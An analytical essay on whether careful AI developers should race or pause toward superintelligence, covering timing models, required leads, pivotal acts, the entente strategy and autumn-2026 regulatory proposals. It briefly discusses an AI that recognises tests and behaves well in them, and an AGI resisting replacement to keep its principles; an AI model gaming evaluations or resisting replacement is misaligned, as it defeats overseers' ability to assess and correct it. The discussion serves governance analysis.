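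He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person can expect to live another 40 years. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching would therefore increase life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everybody is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

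Waiting is a third option, and it is worthwhile as long as a year of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the loss from waiting. That loss is roughly the chance of dying during the year multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well, because someone who dies beforehand has lost nothing if the launch would have killed them anyway. Bostrom uses a death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, to match 40 years of remaining life. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a year of research must therefore lower it by more than about two percentage points to justify the wait. The table gives some of his results for the best delay, where yearly safety progress is the share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes.

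| Yearly safety progress | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress usually makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The long delays lie between the two.

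These figures also depend on other assumptions. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life now, and people discounted the future by 3 per cent a year, the 8-month delay would disappear and the 2.6-year delay would shrink to 1.9 years. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst off would also shorten the delay. A breakthrough against ageing that did not need superintelligence would lengthen it, since people would be less likely to die while waiting.

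One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to its premise, arguing that society should obviously not base its decisions on the interests of existing people alone. Someone replied that governments usually decide on a much narrower basis, giving little weight even to living people in other countries. That is true of governments, but it does not show that the narrower basis is right. Häggström is 58, older than most people alive, and by Bostrom's reasoning should be more impatient than they are, but he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

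### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith accepts the form of the argument but disputes what it implies. He argues that leaving out future generations would be a glaring moral omission. Civilisation also faces a background risk from threats like engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a safe superintelligence might remove. He puts this risk at 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent over a century.

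For living people, Carlsmith uses the actual death rate, about 60 million a year out of 8 billion, or 0.75 per cent. This is less than a third of Bostrom's figure. Bostrom's model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die later, when they are old, so Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years.

The difference in rates has a large effect on the delay. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's death rate gives a delay of 8 months. If superintelligence would remove the background risk entirely, the same equation gives a delay of about 10 years for a background risk of 0.75 per cent a year, and about 29 years for 0.1 per cent.

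The 29 years is not a literal estimate, because the easiest discoveries come first and research would probably not keep up that pace. Carlsmith concludes, more modestly, that delay is worthwhile as long as misalignment risk falls by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

He cautions that the background risk could rise during a delay, for instance if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, and that superintelligence might not make the world safe straight away. He also criticises people who would pause over a misalignment risk of 1 per cent or less, or demand something close to proof before allowing development to resume. If the whole remaining risk is 1 per cent, a year of research can remove at most one percentage point, and probably much less. The pause he describes is also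 an ideal one, which everybody observes and which ends when it should. Bostrom lists ways a real one could go wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during it, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.

Counting the people who would die during a delay strengthens the argument for racing only slightly. Suppose the race in the first example brings AGI forward by two years. About 1.5 per cent of people now alive would otherwise have died in that time, and they benefit only if the outcome is good, which has a chance of 0.415. This adds about 0.6 of a point to the benefit of racing, so racing can reduce safety by up to 6.6 points, instead of 6, and still be worthwhile.

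### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom's most elaborate model comes closest to supporting speed. He expects safety research to advance only moderately before AGI exists, because researchers cannot yet study the AGI itself. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it in their research, which should bring a burst of progress that he calls a "safety windfall". He therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before deploying it widely.

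In his illustration, research reduces risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, then 25 per cent a year for the next year, and much more slowly afterwards. For many starting risks, the best pause lasts about 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. A starting risk of 50 per cent falls to 35 per cent in the first 3.6 months and to about 26 per cent by the end of the pause.

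Racing is most likely to gain more safety than it loses at these rates. Suppose the race lowers every developer's chance of success by six percentage points, as before, but the careful developer wins half the time with a lead of 3.6 months and spends all of it on safety. Its chance of success rises from 0.49 to 0.64, and the total chance of a good outcome is 0.49, compared with 0.415 if it holds back. With a lead of one month, the total is 0.44. If research removes only 10 per cent of the risk a year, even the longer lead gives a total of 0.42, so nearly all the advantage comes from the windfall, whose size Bostrom chose for illustration.

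The pause also has to happen. Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive kinds of pause is for a leader to use up its own lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a matter of months. A pause of 1.3 years would need rivals to wait as well. Carlsmith observes that if everybody races, even to gain a lead they can use for safety, nobody's lead may be worth much.

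The developer would also have to decide when to stop pausing. Bostrom would have it launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it fails. In his model, a system with a 20 per cent risk of causing catastrophe fails a test 20 per cent of the time, so a few tests can expose a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A system that recognises tests and behaves well in them would pass more often than its actual risk warrants, and the developer would end the pause too soon.

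## What the first aligned AGI would have to achieve

If a careful developer wins the race and aligns its AGI, the careless developers still have their chips and staff, and governments are no better at stopping them than before. Suppose ten more developers each build an AGI afterwards, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody intervenes, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The earlier calculation, in which racing gained six percentage points, excluded these later risks because it was based on the assumption that the first AGI determines the outcome, which holds only if somebody uses that AGI to stop or contain the later ones.

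The winner would have other problems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that misalignment might first appear in one of the AGI's more powerful successors. Aligning an AGI also would not stop its owner from misusing it, or a frightened rival from going to war. People who favour racing have suggested several ways for the winner to keep everyone safe, which would require leads of very different lengths.

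### A decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, makes the fullest case for a national lead. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the American-led coalition's in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31.

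If a century of progress takes a decade, which is ten times the normal pace, a gap of 20 to 30 years in military technology takes two to three years to open. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years could be decisive, or a few months if AI research accelerates explosively. At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead would open a gap of only two and a half years. Opening a 20-year gap in three months would require progress at 80 times the normal pace.

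The new weapons would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a losing state could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Katzke and Futerman point out that the advantage would also have to come suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress.

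Weapons also have to be manufactured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. That research suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. An AGI might design a better drone in a day, but factories would still have to build a million of them, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

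An economic advantage takes even longer to build. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AGI makes the leader's economy grow by 30 per cent a year while the rival's grows by 3 per cent. The leader's economy is 6 per cent larger than the rival's after three months, 26 per cent larger after a year, and twice as large after about three years. The ratio stops rising once the rival has AGI and grows as fast.

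### A pivotal act

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI use "pivotal act" to mean a single action, carried out with an aligned AGI, that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying every graphics chip in the world. He offers it as a rough measure of the power required, not as a plan.

Disabling every rival's computers could work with a much shorter lead, because the winner needs to be ahead only until it has acted. In 2008, Yudkowsky described an extreme first-mover case in which a three-day lead was enough. But the developer would first have to use most of its lead to make sure that the AGI was aligned, because a system with this ability would be disastrous if nobody controlled it.

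A single action might not be enough either. If chip factories kept running, the winner would have to destroy them too or police them for years, which is a government's job. It would also be attacking the property of nuclear-armed states. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that just planning a pivotal act makes the race worse, because it gives rivals and governments good reason to see the developer as a threat.

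### Defences for everyone

A less aggressive plan, which doesn't require disarming anyone, is to use an aligned AGI to find and repair weaknesses before careless or hostile systems exploit them. The lead must then be long enough to find the weaknesses and get protection to the people who need it.

GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. According to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, it turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so for a time the fixes helped attackers. Software updates reach most people within days or weeks, but vaccines and better ventilation against engineered diseases would take months or years.

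Aschenbrenner doubts that defence would be enough. Technology has steadily made destruction cheaper, and he expects superintelligence to continue the trend, for instance by enabling pathogens that spread silently before they kill. Defence is also the plan that depends least on building the first AGI. If protecting people turns out to be easy, an aligned AGI that arrived second could probably do it, unless the first had already caused a catastrophe.

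### The entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democratic governments seeks a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the same offer served them better than competing. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

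Amodei doesn't say how large the lead would have to be, but the coalition would need to stay ahead until its last serious rival gave in, and a rival that expected to catch up in six months would have good reason to wait. Aschenbrenner proposes a similar bargain and suggests a lead of about two years. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

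Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as proof that this approach works, because the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a non-proliferation regime. But this precedent supports a deal between rivals better than it supports terms set by a winner. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not get its main rival, the Soviet Union, to accept any limits in that time. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970, by which time the Soviet Union had a vast arsenal and had helped to write the treaty.

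*The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) calls the entente a "suicide race", because Max Tegmark thinks both sides would lose whichever of them finished first. He argues that a Western race to AGI virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners even though AGI is closer than any method of controlling it. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT whose group has studied AI safety since 2017, challenged supporters to publish a plan for aligning an AGI. He would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner's AGI to be under control, and so would have no reason to hide its method.

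He instead proposes that each country set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, but could not deploy AGI until they had quantitative evidence that it was safe. The United States and China could later harmonise their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

A commenter replied that the disagreement depends on which danger is greater. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of doom at 5 to 25 per cent and the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody prevents it, at 50 to 75 per cent. The entente may look worthwhile on those figures, but the higher one is the risk from AGI controlled by the wrong people, not from an AGI that obeys nobody.

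The entente is also hard to reconcile with the premise that governments are weak. A coalition that could control the chip trade, keep its members together and impose terms on China could probably regulate a few companies at home. Supporters might answer that AGI would give governments the ability they now lack, but governments would then depend on whoever controlled the AGI.

### The leads that exist

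No developer has a two-year lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares public models on a common index and measures how long after the first closed model each open-weight model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Once a company releases a model's weights, every careless developer with enough chips can build on them.

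The leading companies are also close to one another. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported October scores in which OpenAI's and Google's best models tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. Kimi scored 55, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 58. In the November announcement that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His range is longer than Raschka's three months. Unreleased models may explain part of the difference, since Raschka cautions that companies may reach a given score privately well before they release anything.

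| Use of the first aligned AGI | Lead needed | Is a lead of 3 to 12 months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive military advantage | One to three years, or months if research accelerates explosively | Only at the upper end or with a large acceleration |
| Economic dominance | About three years to double a rival's size | No |
| Pivotal act | Time to check the AGI, prepare and act | Possibly, if checking is quick |
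| Defences for everyone | Time for protection to reach people | For software, but probably not for biology |
| Entente | About two years, perhaps far more | Probably not |

Any time a developer uses for safety work also shortens the lead it has left afterwards. Aschenbrenner thinks safety might require a six-month delay in the middle of the acceleration, which he would take out of the lead. That would leave 18 months of a two-year lead, but the delay is twice as long as a three-month lead. Lifland thinks the risk would become very small only after many years of slowdown, and in that case no existing lead would be long enough for the safety work, let alone for anything afterwards.

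### Turning a short lead into a long one

Supporters can reply that a lead of a given length would matter more once AI does the research. The gap in ability between two developers is roughly the length of the lead multiplied by the speed of progress. At today's speed, a three-month lead puts a developer three months of progress ahead. If AI makes research ten times faster for both developers, the same lead is equivalent to 30 months of progress at today's speed.

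The rival would still reach every level three months after the leader. Raschka's figures are consistent with this, since the lag does not grow steadily. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the frontier when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026, after AI had begun to speed up research at the leading companies. The reply therefore works best for advantages that a developer could use within three months, which might include hacking a rival's computers but would not include building a fleet of drones or bargaining with China.

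It also assumes that the careful developer accelerates as much as everybody else. Suppose this developer lets AI speed up its research only fourfold, while a careless rival three months behind accepts a tenfold increase once it reaches the same stage. When the rival gets there, the leader is 12 months of ordinary progress ahead. The rival then gains six months of ordinary progress on the leader every month, so it overtakes the leader after two months.

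This difference in speed is likely, because careful developers are wary of using AI to improve AI, which would extend their lead. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that such improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz's summary, the principles for legislation that Amodei published in November include a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

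### Winning without control over the losers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even winning the race would bring control. People who favour racing often seem to picture a level of AI capability at which a system dominates every system below it, including those just below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the advantage may instead depend on the size of the gap between competitors. On a numbered scale of capability, a developer at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

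A large lead is hard to gain, partly because a laggard can steal the leader's model or train its own on the leader's answers, which is cheaper than making the original advance. On a five-level scale of security, where level 5 would stop the most determined operations by the best-equipped states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025. Aschenbrenner also feared that China might steal an automated AI researcher, use it less cautiously and reach superintelligence first. If theft failed, a state about to lose could turn to sabotage.

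They accept that none of this is conclusive and that AI might improve companies' security. They argue that the hoped-for explosive acceleration would make AI harder to control, and that a country cannot use a system it does not control to dominate others.

They express their conclusion by lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff if both sides wait. If the other side waits, a country gets 3 whether it races or not. If the other side races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. Racing is therefore never worse than waiting in their table, so the case for waiting depends on their further claim that racing makes a country's rivals more likely to race.

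Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead in models would become military domination. He complains that supporters of racing treat models as decisive and give too little attention to manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. Aschenbrenner's record partly supports Bauschard's complaint. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the 2024 forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and the plan to make a rival accept terms depends on a forecast about politics.

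### Holding the winner to account

If a careful company did gain an advantage that no rival could match, its own government could not match it either. Katzke and Futerman warn that the people in charge of such a system could overpower their own democracy. That warning applies to any race, but it is especially awkward for an argument that starts from the premise that governments are too weak to make companies slow down.

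Today a government could cut the power to a data centre or arrest a company's directors. The company also needs customers, investors and staff, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. An AGI that did the staff's work, earned its own money and planned better than any ministry would free the company from much of this dependence. So a government that cannot regulate the company before it wins the race would be even less able to do so afterwards. If the government lacked only the will to act, the company's victory might frighten it into acting, but perhaps too late.

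Amodei shares much of this concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. According to The Decoder, he also worries about too few "fingers on the button". Karpf concludes from this that Amodei should not be the one to decide how fast the industry moves. Karpf describes Anthropic as the company winning the race, and notes that it was preparing to go public while telling investors of a potential $30 trillion market.

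A supporter of racing can answer that a well-meaning company that nobody oversees would still be better than an AGI that obeys no one. This is persuasive if those are the only two possibilities, but the fifth premise then depends on a few people staying well-meaning for as long as their advantage lasts.

### Whether the winner could bind itself

The best reply is that a careful developer could limit its own power before it wins the race. Katzke and Futerman suggest building an AI that would put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Anthropic already attempts something similar in its constitution for Claude, where it asks the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If the training worked, the company's leaders could not use the model to take over.

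They could, however, train a replacement without those principles. The AGI could prevent this only by resisting replacement, which is what developers fear from a misaligned system. A developer would need great confidence in an AGI's values before letting it overrule everyone, and current tests cannot provide that confidence.

An AGI that refused to seize power illegitimately should also refuse to wreck another country's data centres on a company's orders. This would rule out most pivotal acts and any private attempt at military dominance. The company could still build defences, or wait for a legitimate government to authorise force. The stricter the limits on its AGI, the more the company would need governments' help to deal with careless developers.

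OpenAI is a discouraging precedent for company governance. In November 2023 the board of its controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but staff and investors had enough influence to reverse the decision. Anthropic's withdrawal of its safety promise in 2026 is a milder precedent.

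Outside scrutiny is more promising. Anthropic has agreed to admit evaluators who would check whether it keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. They might notice an attempt to train an AGI that was secretly loyal to a few executives, but they could not stop it. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors' reports matter because a regulator can act on them.

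A company could go further and give outsiders a share of control over its models, or the power to shut down its computers. It would have to do so while it still needed their cooperation, and they would have to be strong enough to use these powers against its wishes. Before winning the race, the careful developer would then be helping to build some of the regulatory capacity that, according to the second premise, will not arrive in time.

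## What else weak institutions could recommend

The weakness of governments does not imply that careful developers should hurry. Developers influence how weak governments are and how long those governments have to prepare. A weak government, or a company that gets no help from one, also has ways to reduce the danger other than hurrying.

### Whether the weakness is fixed

A race can make the second premise true. Suppose AGI is 24 months away, and Congress takes four months to pass a law like the SAFE AI Act, with most of its measures starting 18 months after that. Those measures would take effect two months before AGI arrives. If a race brings AGI forward by six months, they would take effect four months after it arrives, even though the government is no weaker than before.

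Companies also influence which laws pass. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive AI models. OpenAI opposed it. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs but that "we are not certain of this". The governor vetoed it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53. Amodei also publicly opposed a 2025 attempt in Congress to ban state AI laws without replacing them with federal law. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

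Election spending has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Leicht explains in *Failing the Future*, an April 2026 essay, that the group hoped to copy the cryptocurrency industry, which had defeated a few critics so visibly that the rest of Congress grew afraid to regulate it. One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate responsible for New York's AI safety law, who used the attacks to raise his profile and attract donations. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

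So the charge that developers weaken governments fits some developers much better than others, and nobody has shown how much difference the money made. Leicht expected people to keep arguing about its effect on Bores's race whatever the result. The spending also didn't keep AI off the agenda. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their Senate leader's spokesperson said AI would be a top priority, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

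The earlier calculation of whether racing helps left out its effect on governments. In that example, the chance of a good outcome was 0.415 if the careful developer held back and 0.475 if it raced without making anyone's AGI less safe. Suppose a successful halt would raise the chance to 0.80, and that a halt is 20 per cent likely if the developer holds back and supports regulation. The chance of a good outcome from holding back is then 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.415, or about 0.49. Racing loses its advantage if it cuts the chance of a halt from 20 per cent to 5. If racing also makes AGI three percentage points less likely to be safe, a cut to 13 per cent is enough.

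A small company could reasonably assume that its conduct hardly affects the chance of a halt. The leading developers have less excuse for assuming this, because politicians ask them what is possible.

### Who should create political will

Holden Karnofsky defended Anthropic's withdrawal of its safety promise partly by citing the lack of political will. He wrote that the situation might be different if there were strong, broad support for treating AI like nuclear power, but that there was not, and he feared that "overreaching" could do harm.

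One critic replied that political will depends partly on what companies say. The critic argued that frontier developers had a responsibility to create it by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable, but that Amodei had made the idea seem unworthy of discussion. Another noted that Karnofsky had written that the matter could not be left to the companies, but only in one sentence deep in a long document. This critic asked what Anthropic was doing about it. A defender answered that the new policy was an attempt to help, because legislators can learn from it what risks Anthropic's models pose and which safeguards the whole industry would need. Others observed that Anthropic's leaders would become very rich when the company went public, which gave them a reason to find a pause unrealistic.

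Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's own reasoning obliged it to campaign harder for regulation, but they also suggested a smaller step. Anthropic had said that few organisations could review its risk reports properly, and it could have encouraged new ones to form by promising to work with them.

Karnofsky was right about the politics of February 2026, when one defender of the policy thought it extremely unlikely that company commitments would lead to regulation. But by December, members of Congress had written three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The hacking abilities of Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face probably did more to change minds than any company's arguments. Still, a company that had spent those months preparing legislators for a slowdown would have had a better chance of getting one.

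### The proposals of autumn 2026

The heads of the companies changed their public position within a few months. In July, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration who had been shaken by the Hugging Face breach. He now said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. In September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the remark that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes.

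Three days later Amodei published his plan for outside evaluators inside companies, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian states. He wrote that the steps need not come strictly in that order and that pacing does not mean halting training. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Altman, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the plan within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, and Washington called it a hoax. The White House Accord came 17 days after the essay.

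On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
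4. A company waits, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The government limits how fast capabilities advance, by blocking models that pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

He wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he wanted existing liability for harm to continue, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes. The fourth principle has the clearest effect on speed. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, well short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped for. The fifth could delay it much longer, depending on where the government set the thresholds.

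Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But they do not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They do think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is already harder to monitor than an earlier model's, such a limit might apply soon.

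These proposals refute the claim that the leading developers would never support restraint, which is one form of the claim that restraint is politically impossible. In June an outside expert said that Musk would never agree to a slowdown, but by mid-September Musk was speaking favourably of one. Investors did not clearly punish restraint either. Anthropic had gone public by then, and Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced its training delay and 14-day wait, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

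The proposals are weaker evidence that anyone will slow down, because in a stag hunt a player that intends to rush also gains by promising to wait. Amodei still rejects a pause, and the companies were asking governments for rules that did not yet exist and may never exist. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects Trump to veto anything that Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, thinks some Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may work with Democrats.

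### Who should set the pace

In September, Karpf welcomed the idea of slower development but objected to letting companies design the rules. Karpf thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way.

The embedded evaluators were Karpf's main example. Unlike bank supervisors, they would depend on the company's permission, and the company's own staff might earn several times as much as they do. Karpf expects the evaluators to apply for jobs at the company or to be outmatched, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron. Karpf would prefer that the government use powers it already has. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

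Amodei's November principles address part of this. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could endanger the public. He now wants the law to require evaluators and let the government act on their findings. Karpf's concern about who writes the rules remains, since Anthropic proposed the length of the waiting period and OpenAI proposed the measure of capability. Legislators without expert staff would struggle to improve on either.

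Antitrust law is another obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint pause might count as such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of an antitrust case might deter companies even from clearly beneficial joint safety tests. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, raised the same problem after Anthropic suggested a coordinated, verified pause.

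Removing this obstacle takes very little regulatory capacity, so even a government too weak to supervise a slowdown could permit one. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, and Congress could write a narrow antitrust exemption.

### What each response asks of government

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, matched plans to levels of political will in an October 2025 post. Plan A assumes enough will for a strong international agreement, which might slow AI for ten years. In Plan B, the US government makes extending the lead of American companies a top national priority, leaving one to three years for safety work. Plan C assumes that the government helps little but the leading company will spend much of a two- to nine-month lead on safety. In Plan D, the company is unwilling to do even that,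 so perhaps 10 to 30 concerned employees do what safety work they can.

In Greenblatt's scheme, less political will leaves less time for safety, but that is not by itself a reason to go faster. A supporter of racing can reply that Plan C depends on a careful company being ahead, so one has to get ahead first. That supports keeping a lead, which a company might do without bringing AGI forward if its rivals also slowed down.

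The table lists more specific responses, starting with those that ask least of a government.

| Response | What it needs from government | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spend a lead on safety | Nothing | Ends when a rival catches up |
| Leave the race and publish safety research | Nothing, though public money would help | Rivals may not use the research |
| Agree with other companies to slow down | Assurance about antitrust law | Companies can withdraw |
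| Limit the computing power used for AI research | A law, and inspectors who can see how companies use their chips | Companies can look for ways round it |
| Build the ability to stop later | Money, staff and disclosure laws | Slows nothing until somebody uses it |
| Approve each model on evidence that it is safe | Expert staff, deep access and tested methods | Regulators may approve a dangerous model |

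### Rules that a weak government can enforce

A government with few experts has reason to prefer rules that need little judgement. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides methods of slowing AI into limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time. Limits on inputs are popular because they are easy for officials to measure and for companies to agree to. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers.

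Leicht thinks such limits are also fairly easy to game. A company might record research as customer service, for instance, or get more progress out of the computing power it is still allowed. Leicht wants governments to combine all three methods in sequence. Simple thresholds also go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within months of the veto the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently trained the base model for DeepSeek-R1 with a final run that cost less than $6 million.

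Under Amodei's fifth principle, officials would decide whether safety had kept up with capability. Lifland still prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research. Amodei wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but Lifland doubts any process can avoid contested decisions while the science of risk assessment is so poor. Even so, Lifland would let the government block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

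Leicht expects American politicians to try to slow AI soon, with or without an agreement with China. If nobody has prepared a workable method by then, he predicts they will shut down a company or two, ban new models, or call in the chief executives and forbid them to let AI improve itself. This prediction gives people who favour rapid progress a reason to help design a better method now. It also undermines the assumption that a weak government will do nothing. Such a government may act late and crudely, and a company that had raced because it expected no action would be an obvious target.

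### Building the ability to stop later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. They argue that nobody knows what the most powerful AI systems will be able to do, so rules written in advance will probably be wrong. Their example is a 1992 American law on home recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But an agency takes years to hire experts and set up secure systems for handling secrets, so a government that waits until the danger is plain won't be ready in time.

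The measures they propose are mostly about information:

- Companies would report sensitive details to a federal office and publish the rest, and independent auditors would later check whether they followed their own safety plans.
- Employees could report serious dangers to the government without fear of dismissal, even if no law had been broken. SB 53 protects only staff whose work concerns catastrophic risks.
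- An agency, which can revise a definition faster than a legislature, would decide which models count as frontier models.
- Government and independent testers would get more money, and companies could share safety information without fear of antitrust cases.

Winter and Bullock say these measures would barely slow innovation. A reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order behind it. The government went without those reports because it lacked the political will, not because the task was difficult.

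They argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money on such preparation because even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost. A draft bill offered far less, $100 million a year, to CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models.

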